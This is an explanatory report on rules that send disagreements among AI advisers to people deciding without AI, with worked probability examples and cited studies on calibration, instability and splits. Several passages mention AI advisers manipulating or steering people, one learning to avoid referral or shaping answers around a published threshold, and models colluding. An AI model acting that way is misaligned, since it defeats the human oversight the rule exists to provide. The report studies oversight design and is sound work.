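# When AI advisers disagree: giving the deciding vote to people working without AI

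## What is an unassisted tiebreak, and what is it for?

An unassisted tiebreak is a decision rule for institutions that take advice from several AI systems. The institution puts the same question to each system separately. If the systems give a clear common answer, the institution acts on it. Otherwise, a group of people working without AI decides.

The rule has four parts. The *panel* is the set of AI advisers, which are systems that recommend an answer to a question but have no power to decide it. The *trigger* is the test, which the institution fixes in advance, for whether the panel has failed to reach a clear answer. For example, advisers might recommend different things, report low confidence, or keep changing their answers when someone repeats the question. The *unassisted body* is the group of people who then deliberate and decide without using AI. The *fallback* settles the matter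 if the body also fails to decide, for instance because its members divide equally. Sending a question from the panel to the body is a *referral*, which research papers on similar systems call escalation or deferral.

Such a rule could apply to medical scans or loan applications. This report focuses on a harder case, advice on moral and long-term questions, where a mistake may be permanent and nobody can look up the right answer afterwards.

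### The long reflection and the fear of steering

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that once humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level, it should spend a long time working out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible with the universe's resources. They call this period the long reflection. MacAskill has suggested that it could last hundreds or thousands of years (in the notes 80,000 Hours published with an interview), tens of thousands (in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill*), or perhaps a million (in a remark quoted in the EA Forum's *Long reflection*). Ord speaks of centuries or more, and has said that he did not mean the idea as an exact proposal.

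The argument for reflecting first rests on past moral errors. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, give the example of Immanuel Kant, an early champion of universal democracy who also thought that women had no place in civil society. *For A Deep Reflection* applies the point to space, suggesting that if people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Present-day moral theories also differ on what a good settlement would look like. Totalism measures a population by its total welfare, so it can favour enormous numbers of barely happy lives. Critical-level views count a life as a gain only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, so they could rank the same population as worse than none at all.

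The main reason to involve AI is speed. *For A Deep Reflection* contains the claim that AI-assisted thinking might at some point achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* adds that if AI accelerates technological change, people may need AI advice just to understand what is happening. Some of the philosophy also can't wait until humanity is safer. Ord would secure humanity's survival first and leave the rest until later, but a reviewer of his book *The Precipice* objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that some philosophical questions bear on which risks to reduce.

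The fear of *steering* weighs against this. Steering is influence by AI advisers that moves people toward conclusions they would not reach by sound reflection of their own, and it could be deliberate. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes his worry that an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, might choose its answers to manipulate people in the service of a hidden agenda. Bostrom suggested building several oracles with different code and comparing their answers.

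It could also happen without any agenda. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research which found that language models prefer inaction over action in moral dilemmas even more strongly than people do. The models' answers, unlike people's, also shifted with the yes-or-no framing of a question. A shared bias toward inaction could tilt every adviser the same way on a choice between acting and waiting.

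People seem to be poor at noticing the influence. In a 2023 study described in Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, participants who read a model's advice moved toward it but believed that it had not swayed them. Wolff's dissertation on moral advice found AI advice about as persuasive as human advice, though in its first study, on sacrificial dilemmas, only advice to respect moral rules had much effect, not advice to maximise welfare. The evidence therefore shows that AI has ordinary persuasive power over moral judgement, but not that it has any special power. Even so, a few widely used systems could influence a great many people at once.

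### One question from start to finish

Suppose a commission must decide on a plan to settle other star systems under a charter. Once the ships leave, nobody can recall them or amend the charter. The commission can approve the plan now or wait, and it has three AI advisers, each from a different developer.

Using three models from different developers probably gives the commission more to compare than three copies of one model would. INSEAD Knowledge's *How your choice of AI shapes your decisions* reports a comparison in which models from different companies gave managers materially different advice, with different reasoning styles and thresholds for escalating a problem.

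Before it asks anything, the commission writes down its trigger. Three advisers choosing between two options always produce a majority, so a simple majority rule would never send a disagreement to the humans. The commission therefore demands unanimity, along with a minimum level of confidence and an answer that stays the same on repetition. (Where to set those thresholds is a problem of its own.)

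It then puts the question to each adviser separately, with the same evidence. Two recommend approval, arguing that a species confined to one planetary system remains exposed to a single catastrophe. The third recommends waiting because the charter would permanently commit the settlements to one contested theory of population ethics. Under this trigger, two against one is a *split*, because the advisers recommend different answers and no answer has the required majority.

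So the commission refers the question to twelve people and gives them the evidence. Under the strict form of the rule, they do not see the advisers' recommendations or arguments, because a persuasive AI brief would steer them, which the rule exists to prevent. A looser version would let them read the conflicting briefs and ban only further use of AI. Reading the briefs would change how they decide. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of human teams answering questions with two AI agents, the teams treated agreement between the agents as a reason to trust them. When the agents disagreed, the teams grew more cautious and more often failed to use advice that would have helped.

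The twelve deliberate and vote. Seven votes for waiting would settle the matter. If they split six to six, the fallback applies, such as a casting vote for the chair or a standing instruction to wait ten years and ask again. If all three advisers had firmly and consistently recommended approval, the ships would have left and the twelve would not have met.

### Tiebreak, veto and advice

That last possibility separates a tiebreak from the two better-known ways of keeping people involved. Under an advisory arrangement, people read the AI systems' recommendations and make every decision themselves. Under a veto, people can stop a decision the AI systems have reached, but the veto alone doesn't let them replace it with another.

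| Arrangement | All three advisers recommend approval | The advisers split |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted tiebreak | The plan goes ahead; the body has no say | The body chooses, without AI |
| Human veto | The plan goes ahead unless the humans block it | There is no joint recommendation to block, so some other rule must settle the question |
| AI advice | The commission reads the recommendation and decides | The commission reads the conflicting recommendations and decides |

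A tiebreak gives people less power than a veto in an *agreed case*, where the panel meets the required majority, and more power when the panel splits. Someone who fears that all the advisers will recommend something terrible should want a veto. A tiebreak suits someone who trusts the advisers when they agree but distrusts any one of them alone.

An unassisted tiebreak also avoids part of a standard complaint about human control. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) compares a human veto over wiser AI systems to letting a rank amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If the AI usually judges better, then it is usually right when the two conflict, and the veto makes decisions worse. Under a tiebreak, the amateur could not overrule a move that three champions agreed on, and would choose only when they disagreed. However, the analogy gives no reason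 to think the amateur would choose well.

### The case for the rule

Human attention is scarce, and an unassisted tiebreak uses little of it because people do no work on cases where the AI advisers agree. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* observe that human oversight could become a bottleneck in a world full of powerful AI systems. A daily check takes little time, but a person who had to understand every decision would slow everything down.

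How much that saves depends on how often advisers disagree, which may be often. The most similar method that has been measured is the "hybrid confirmation tree", which *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested on ten existing datasets in fields such as skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. One person and one AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen no AI advice breaks the tie. The share of cases that needed the second person ranged from 22% in a dataset on the tone of book reviews to 49% in one on fake hotel reviews. These rates measure disagreement between a person and an AI system, so they are only a loose guide to how often a panel of AI advisers would disagree.

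Another estimate assumes three advisers who err independently, each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. The chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51.2%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. They are therefore unanimous on 52% of questions, and a commission that demands unanimity should expect to refer the other 48% to its human body. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that even ideal independent advisers often split, so a split does not mean that the panel has malfunctioned.

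The same arithmetic gives the best reason to let an answer stand when the advisers agree on it. When those three advisers are unanimous, they are right 98% of the time (51.2 out of 52), far more often than any one of them. The institution can therefore use AI where it is most reliable and save its people for the questions on which the advisers disagree. The 98% figure assumes that the advisers make errors independently, which is unlikely for real AI systems trained on similar data. It also assumes that there is a right answer, which some philosophers would deny for the settlement question.

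Sending disputed cases to people also has an intuitive appeal, since the AI advisers look least trustworthy there. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) describes a related shortcut, which asks for human input wherever a model predicts that the AI and a human will disagree most. The paper points out that a large disagreement does not show that resolving it will improve the result. The tiebreak has the same problem. The three advisers' disagreement about the charter is a reason to doubt each of them, but it does not show that twelve people would do better.

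Another argument for the unassisted tiebreak is that it gives people practice at deciding without AI. Berger and colleagues warn that people who always decide with an AI recommendation in front of them may lose the skill to decide without one, and they present independent human judgement as a possible safeguard. An unassisted body has to reason for itself, so keeping such bodies working means that some people in society still know how. This is plausible but untested for the tiebreak. Berger and colleagues measured accuracy in data that others had already collected, and did not follow anyone's skills over time. The argument also conflicts with the first one, because the fewer questions the panel refers, the more time the rule saves and the less practice anyone gets.

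The two strongest objections to the rule are that it sends the questions capable AI systems found hardest to the people with the least help in answering them, and that it does nothing when the advisers agree and are wrong. They may agree on a wrong answer because they share an error or because one of them has learned how to avoid a referral.

### Has anyone proposed it?

A short search found no published proposal of the complete rule and no institution that uses it, though several people have proposed or built parts of it.

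On long-term questions, the nearest proposal is in the same essay by Bentham's Bulldog, a guest post for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. The essay defends handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are trustworthy and good at philosophy. To stop any one company from using its model to promote its own interests, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments might require the leading models, such as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, to converge on a plan before power is handed over, with investigators checking for collusion. This is in effect a panel with a demanding agreement rule. The essay does not cover what should happen if the models fail to converge, which is when the tiebreak would be used.

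The hybrid confirmation tree has the missing half, a person who breaks ties without AI, but it has only one AI system and its test questions had known answers. Eloquent Analytics, a working piece of software, comes closer in structure. According to its documentation, several AI specialists propose the next step in a process, and a fixed program called the "arbiter" adds up their weighted support. If the margin passes a threshold, the step goes ahead. If every specialist has contributed and there is still no consensus, the process stops and waits for human input. The software therefore has a panel, a trigger and a referral, but its documented steps don't require the human to work without AI.

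Writers on AI advice to company boards propose a similar division of labour. Engelland (2026), in *Why consensus is not verification*, an article on the Thomson Reuters website, calls agreement among AI advisers a "green light" and says the board should be discussing the points where they diverge. This is a company's view of good practice, and it describes advice rather than a tiebreak, because the executive makes the final judgement whether or not the advisers agree. Engelland also mentions code-review tools whose AI agents settle routine changes by majority vote but must agree unanimously on irreversible ones.

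## What counts as a tie among AI advisers?

Splits among the AI advisers, low confidence and changing answers can each trigger a referral to the unassisted body. Each trigger needs its own measurement and threshold, and the thresholds determine how many questions the body receives.

### Splits

Splits are the easiest to measure, because the institution only has to count recommendations. The threshold is the size of the majority it requires.

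Take five advisers who each have a 90% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and who make errors independently. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(5, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(5−*k*), where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* advisers out of five. This gives 59.0% for all five, 32.8% for four and 7.3% for three. With the rare cases in which most of the advisers are wrong added in, the results are:

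| Required majority | Questions referred | Wrong answers accepted per 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 41% | 1 |
| Four of five | 8% | 46 |
| Three of five | 0% | 856 |

Requiring unanimity seems to give the body much more work for little benefit here. Compared with a four-of-five rule, it sends the body another 33% of all questions, and on those questions the four advisers who agree are right 99.9% of the time, so the body could hardly do better. When the advisers divide three to two, the majority is right only 90% of the time, which is no better than one adviser alone, so people have a more realistic chance of improving the result. Adding advisers also makes unanimity harder to reach, and with ten of the same quality, 65% of questions would go to the body.

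Real AI systems tend to make some of the same errors, so they should agree more often than this calculation suggests. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five models from five developers, and all five gave the same verdict on 79. A rule requiring unanimity would have referred the other 21 to people. The average agreement Madur reports for those 21 implies that about fifteen split four to one and six split three to two, so a rule requiring four of the five to agree would have referred about six. Madur wrote the scenarios alone, and many follow well-known philosophical examples such as the trolley problem.

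Everyday disputes seem to divide models more. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On average, two models gave the same verdict 71% of the time. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict, which left more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question.

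With three or more options, advisers may not reach even a simple majority. If the five advisers are still each right 90% of the time and spread their errors evenly over two wrong options, they split two-two-one on about 0.6% of questions. If they choose among the three options at random, they split this way on 37% of questions.

The choice of options can also create a split. Suppose the space settlement commission asks its five advisers whether to approve the plan, wait ten years or wait fifty years. Two choose approval, two choose ten years and one chooses fifty. No option has a majority, but waiting would have won three to two if the commission had offered only "approve" and "wait". Asking the advisers to rank the options doesn't always help, because one majority may prefer approval to ten years, another ten years to fifty, and a third fifty years to approval. The commission needs to decide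 beforehand whether to group similar options and whether a cycle like this counts as a split.

Abstentions raise a similar problem. If four advisers agree and the fifth declines to answer, everyone who voted agrees, but there are only four matching recommendations. Suppose each adviser abstains on a random tenth of questions and is otherwise right 90% of the time. A rule that requires five matching recommendations then refers 65% of questions, compared with 41% if no adviser abstained.

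A model may also abstain for reasons other than doubt. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models judge their own accuracy, most refusals to recall a word from a well-known text were about copyright. The format of the question matters too. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a dilemma without asking for a verdict, 21% of the replies contained none, compared with 2% or less in two formats that asked for one.

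Finally, advisers may differ in quality. Four advisers who are each right 95% of the time would refer 19% of questions under a unanimity rule. Adding a fifth who is right only 70% of the time more than doubles this, to 43%. The standard remedy for independent voters is to weight each vote by log(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the voter's accuracy, which would give each of the stronger advisers about 3.5 times the weight of the weak one. However, an institution can set these weights only if it knows how often each adviser is right, and nobody has that record for long-term moral questions.

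### Low confidence

An adviser's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. The simplest way to measure it is to ask for a number from 0 to 100.

The threshold depends on what errors and referrals cost. C. K. Chow set out the basic rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an unclear input instead of guessing. Let *p* be the probability that the panel's answer is right, *E* the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a referral. Acting on the answer costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average, so the institution should refer when this exceeds *R*, or equivalently when *p* < 1 − *R*/*E*.

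Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units and a referral causes a loss of 5. If the panel's answer has a 90% chance of being right, acting on it loses 10 units on average, so the institution should refer the decision. If the chance is 97%, the average loss is only 3 units, so the institution should act on the answer. The break-even point is 1 − 5/100, or 95%.

This version assumes that the body never makes mistakes. If the body is wrong with probability *q*, a referral costs *R* + *qE*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *q* − *R*/*E*. If the body gets 20% of the referred questions wrong, the threshold in the example drops from 95% to 75%. An institution that overestimates the body's accuracy will therefore refer too many questions.

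Irreversible decisions raise the threshold again. If wrongly approving the settlement charter causes a loss of 10,000 units, the basic rule gives a threshold of 99.95%, so in practice the commission would refer every recommendation to approve. Wrongly waiting does less harm, because the commission can ask again later. If that loss is only 10 units, the threshold for a recommendation to wait is 50%. The commission could sensibly use different thresholds for the two answers.

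The *p* in Chow's rule is the probability that the panel is right, not the confidence of any one adviser. Two independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time are right 98.8% of the time when they agree on a yes-or-no question. Their joint answer passes a 95% threshold that neither would pass alone. Shared errors would reduce this gain, so an institution that can't estimate them may prefer to apply the threshold to each adviser.

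Chow's rule works only if the adviser's stated confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the adviser is right. A calibrated adviser is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. If an adviser overstates its confidence by ten points, a 95% threshold lets through answers that have only an 85% chance of being right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied how language models make this choice for themselves. They gave eight models prediction tasks, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. They varied the stated accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time. That level was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family.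 For two other models the estimate was above 100%, which means they would escalate most cases even if the prediction were certain to be right.

The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared estimated and actual accuracy in 304 combinations of model and condition, and found overconfidence in 66%. Averages could hide errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some toxic-comment cases.

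These results are a strong reason not to let the advisers decide when to refer. On moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider this appropriate uncertainty. But in an unassisted tiebreak, escalation at that rate would send the body most of the moral questions the panel received. An institution can at least control the workload if it asks the advisers for a number and applies its own threshold.

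Newer models still have calibration problems, to widely varying degrees. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 questions about a set of synthetic financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5%, but was right on 83%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it stated at least 90% confidence, averaging 94.5% confidence and 95% accuracy on those answers. The exact gaps are uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, but Sánchez found many confident errors under every scoring method tried.

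ConfidenceBench tested fifteen slightly older models and scored each by the average squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A perfect score is 0, and guessing at random on the four-option questions while stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, and five models scored worse than 0.1875.

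On very hard questions, confidence may be more useful for ranking answers than for setting a fixed threshold. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 problems that remained after checks, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Selecting problems with high forecasts probably exaggerates the overconfidence, and a forecast of success is not the same as confidence in a finished answer. Still, when a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher forecast 71% of the time.

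An institution with many questions could therefore refer the 10% of them on which its advisers are least confident, whatever confidence numbers the advisers give. This wouldn't help a commission with a single charter to decide on. The commission also couldn't check calibration directly on a moral question that has no agreed answer. It would have to assume that an adviser calibrated on financial documents is also calibrated on population ethics, and none of these studies tests that.

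### Instability

*Instability* is an adviser's tendency to change its answer when someone repeats or rewords the question, or gives it longer to think. The basic test is to ask the same question several times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how much the verdicts varied across runs with normalised entropy, −(1/log *K*) Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, where *K* is the number of possible verdicts and *p*ₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*. The result is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs divide evenly among all *K* verdicts.

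Over three runs, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time on 96% of their dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 87%. Madur's newer models changed their verdicts across three runs on zero to seven of the 100 scenarios. The threshold should allow for some of this noise. An adviser that gives its usual answer 95% of the time has an 86% chance of giving it in all of three runs, but only a 46% chance of giving it in all of fifteen. If the institution refers a question after any change at all, it will refer more questions just because it runs each one more times.

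Some rewordings change AI verdicts much more than others. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repetition alone. Retelling the same dispute from another point of view flipped 24%, and asking for an explanation before the verdict, rather than after, flipped 23%. People's moral judgements also shift with order and wording, so the unassisted body might also change its verdict when a case is reworded. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it remains unsettled whether the effect is larger in language models.

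Another common check is to reverse the order of the options. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order changed 14.3% of a model's verdicts on ambiguous moral scenarios, and 6.6% after the model had extra training in moral argument. But the training barely changed how often the model sided with whoever was telling the story, even when both parties to the same conflict told it in turn. Developers can apparently make an adviser more consistent without improving its moral judgement.

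A balanced test can also miss a bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten models, varying whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which option came first and what labels the answers had. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased when Huang only swapped "approve" for "oppose". But when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it strongly favored whichever answer affirmed the question, with a bias of 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A commission that asked "Should we approve the charter?" could therefore get a biased answer from a model that had passed the usual check.

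Huang found a promising way around this. The models answered in free text, and a separate model classified each answer as one of the two courses of action. Classifiers from two model families gave the same result for 99.3% of the answers they both scored. The method probably needs clearly defined options, since the human checkers in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study agreed only 66% of the time when they sorted open-ended advice into five categories.

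Changes after longer reasoning are harder to interpret, because the new answer may be better. When Madur switched on the models' reasoning modes, verdicts changed on 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model. The models used very different amounts of extra reasoning, so these rates don't show which is most stable. On the 21 disputed scenarios, there was weak evidence that reasoning brought the models' verdicts somewhat closer together. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that reasoning models still changed 19% of their verdicts when the format changed. A sensible rule would give every adviser the same fixed time to reason and count only changes between answers given within that limit.

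Telling an adviser that someone disagrees is a harsher test. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) asked five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. They then told each model, without any reasons, that another assistant specialised in the field had given the opposite answer. All five models were less accurate after reconsidering, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

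The models lost accuracy because they started with far more right answers than wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the rate at which a model abandons right answers and *b* the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. Revision changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*, so it helps only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For revision to help a model that starts at 90% accuracy, the model must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. In the main experiment, the two smaller open models had ratios of four to six, and the three commercial models had lower ones. In a separate, smaller test of newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and lost no accuracy, but GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points.

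On the same figures, an adviser that changes its answer under pressure was probably right the first time. If it is right 90% of the time and twice as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, a change raises the chance that its first answer was wrong from 10% to about 18%. The change may therefore justify a referral, but the commission shouldn't replace the first answer with the second. It should also record every adviser's answer before any of them learns what the others said, or the advisers may agree out of deference.

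### Which trigger catches the most errors?

A confidence trigger fails when a model is highly confident in a wrong answer. If the model reports 98% confidence and the threshold is 95%, the question never reaches the body. Repeating the question may not help, because a highly confident model tends to give the same wrong answer each time. Another model can expose the error if it doesn't make the same one.

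Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compared several warning signals on questions with known answers. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer triggers a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Warning sign | Exam questions | Trivia with a source text | Trivia from memory | School mathematics |
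|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model gives a different answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Ten repeated answers from one model vary in meaning | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The model's own uncertainty about the words it writes | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Disagreement did best on three of the four tests, with its largest lead in mathematics. The last row averages over a slightly different set of model pairs, so small differences from the other rows mean little. That row also measures the model's internal uncertainty rather than the confidence the model states when asked.

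Gorbett and Jana mainly propose a signal that takes less computation. The second model only reads the first model's answer, and a program measures how improbable the words are according to the second model's probabilities. In one pair of models answering exam questions, this signal was about nine times higher when only the first model was wrong than in the other cases, while the first model's own uncertainty hardly changed.

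The advantage disappears when both models make the same mistake. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, the signal that takes less compute scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. All the models were small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters. The second model was also usually more accurate than the first, so a panel of equally strong advisers might gain less from disagreement than the models in the table did.

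An institution could refer a question if any one of the triggers is met. If advisers split on 8% of questions, show low confidence on 10%, and give unstable answers on 10%, the institution would refer between 10% and 28% of questions, depending on how much the three groups overlap. They probably overlap a good deal. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, reasoning models agreed with one another on 25% of the dilemmas on which they most often rechecked their conclusions, against 82% of those with little rechecking. For a moral question, a split is probably the best main trigger, since the institution can observe it without knowing the right answer or trusting what an adviser says about itself. The institution can then use low confidence and instability to catch some of the cases in which the advisers agree only weakly.

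### Who declares a tie?

The advisers should not declare the tie themselves, because they differ so much in how readily they escalate. The commission's chair is also a poor choice. A chair who dislikes the panel's answer could call it unclear and send the question to a body that might give a more welcome answer, or could overlook a split when the larger group of advisers gives the answer the chair wants. The safest arrangement is for a clerk or a simple program to apply a written test and publish the result.

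The institution has to set its test for a tie before it sees any answers, because small choices about procedure can change the outcome. If each run of the panel has a 10% chance of producing a split, someone who wants a referral and can run it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one. Someone who wants to avoid a referral can keep rerunning the panel until the advisers agree. Moving the instructions or reordering the options can be used in the same way, and the person who does it may honestly believe that it improves the question.

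For the settlement charter, the written test would name the exact version of each adviser, the wording and order of the options, the time allowed for reasoning and the number of runs. It would also set the required majority, the confidence threshold for each answer and the treatment of abstentions. The commission could first try the test on old questions to see how many it would refer to the people working without AI. If the commission publishes the test, an adviser could shape its answers to fall on a particular side of the threshold.

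Classifying the advisers' answers will still require some judgement. An adviser might recommend approving the charter on condition that the settlers can amend it later, which is neither a plain approval nor a recommendation to wait. Two people who haven't seen the other advisers' answers could classify the reply separately. If they disagree about what the adviser recommended, the panel has not given a clear answer, and the question should go to the unassisted body.

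## What does a split tell us about the question?

A split shows only that the AI advisers recommended different things. They may lack a fact, interpret the question differently, or give different weight to the same considerations. Neither option may be better than the other. The cause matters because a vote by twelve people can settle a choice that the facts leave open, but it can't supply a missing fact.

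### Four causes of a split

A simple calculation shows how each cause could divide the advisers on the settlement charter. Let the value of humanity's whole future be 1, and let *p* be the chance that a catastrophe destroys the home planetary system during a ten-year wait. Approving now then saves *p* on average. Let *q* be the chance that the charter contains a serious mistake that ten more years of thought would correct, and let *f* be the share of the future's value that the mistake would destroy. Approving now loses *q* × *f* on average, so it is better than waiting if *p* is greater than *q* × *f*.

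Suppose all three advisers put *q* at 10% and *f* at 2%. The break-even value of *p* is then 0.2%. Two advisers estimate *p* at 1% and recommend approval, while the third estimates it at 0.01% and recommends waiting. They would agree if they knew how dangerous the next ten years were, so the commission should pay for research on the danger and ask them again. Sending the question straight to the unassisted body would only add twelve more guesses about *p*.

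The advisers could also agree on every number but answer different questions. "Approve the plan" might mean launching the ships at once or starting to build them. An adviser that reads it as construction could recommend approval, and one that reads it as the launch could recommend waiting, without the two disagreeing. The commission should say which it meant and put the reworded question to all three.

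The advisers may instead disagree about values. Suppose they read the question the same way and all put *p* at 0.5% and *q* at 10%. Two treat a mistaken theory of population ethics as a modest loss, with *f* at 2%, and recommend approval. The third puts *f* at 50% because it thinks the mistake would ruin half the value of the future. That raises its break-even point to 5%, so it recommends waiting. More research on the danger would not settle the disagreement unless it moved *p* below 0.2% or above 5%. Somebody has to decide how bad the mistake would be, and the case for letting humans choose is strongest here. A philosopher who believes in moral facts could say that the advisers are missing a fact here too, but no observation would reveal it.

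Finally, if *p* and *q* × *f* are both 0.2%, the options are exactly equal on this calculation. Trivial differences in how the advisers handle the question could then split them, and the commission could reasonably toss a coin. A harder case is *parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for when two options can be compared, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

Real splits will often have several causes. To separate them, the commission could fix one assumption at a time. It could first tell every adviser to assume that *p* is 0.5%. If the split disappears, the advisers were disagreeing about the danger. If it remains, the commission could specify what "approve" means, and then how bad a mistake in the charter would be. This is probably more reliable than asking the advisers why they disagree, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. The commission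 should include these follow-up questions in its written test.

### Unclear questions

The best evidence on unclear questions comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 published studies. The tasks included deciding whether a United Nations speech presents climate change as a security threat and deciding whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive language. For each task, 13 language models and three people classified the same 100 texts using the same written instructions, or "codebook".

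The three people were Nakamura, Tan and Yean themselves, who are PhD students trained in political science. They worked separately, without practising or discussing hard cases, so a team trained on the tasks would probably have agreed more often. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to slightly below zero for emotive language. The seven tasks that scored above 0.4 formed the more reliable group.

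The paper measures disagreement among the models with Gini impurity, 2*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. With thirteen models, one dissenter gives 0.14 and two give 0.26.

The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that split the three people as on texts where the people agreed. Average impurity was 0.250 compared with 0.075 on the more reliable tasks, and 0.239 compared with 0.085 on the less reliable ones. However, an impurity of 0.250 means only about two of the thirteen models dissented. If exactly two dissent, three models picked at random will be unanimous 58% of the time, so a small panel can easily agree on a question that divides people.

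The same texts divided other people too. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and gave each of them 20 texts from one study: the 10 that had divided the models most and the 10 that had divided them least. Impurity among the workers averaged 0.38 on the texts that had most divided the models and 0.24 on the others. However, the workers agreed with the three authors less often than the models did, so they were a noisier group overall.

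Experts also disagreed more often about the texts that divided the models. Five political scientists who specialise in the subjects of two of the studies classified 20 texts from their own subject. When the models agreed about a text, two specialists gave the same answer 93% of the time. On the texts that most divided the models, they agreed only 60% of the time, not far above the 50% that coin tosses would produce. The drop is large, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were so few texts.

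A question that divides the AI advisers will often divide the people working without AI too, even if they are experts. The commission should therefore expect close votes on the questions it refers to them, whether or not they judge those questions more accurately than the AI advisers do.

But better wording can sometimes resolve a tie. One of the 14 tasks was to decide whether advice to American leaders in Cold War crises was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. One author wrote a more detailed codebook with examples, clearer definitions and guidance for texts that mixed the two subjects. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the more capable models reached a similar level of agreement with them, but two weaker models did worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

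Practice may explain part of the human improvement, since the same three people classified the same texts again. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test because Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned them to one codebook or the other. Impurity among the workers was 0.42 with the original codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Their agreement with the three authors was only slightly higher with the new codebook, at 66% compared with 60%, and that difference could be due to chance.

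It may be hard to spot an unclear question in advance. Nakamura and colleagues checked whether features such as rare words, negation and hedging predicted disagreement, but the only clear result was that longer texts divided the people more. Disagreement seems to depend on how a particular case fits a particular rule. For example, the models and people had to decide whether the thanks and compliments that members of parliament routinely exchange count as emotive language. The words are easy to understand, but the instructions don't settle the answer.

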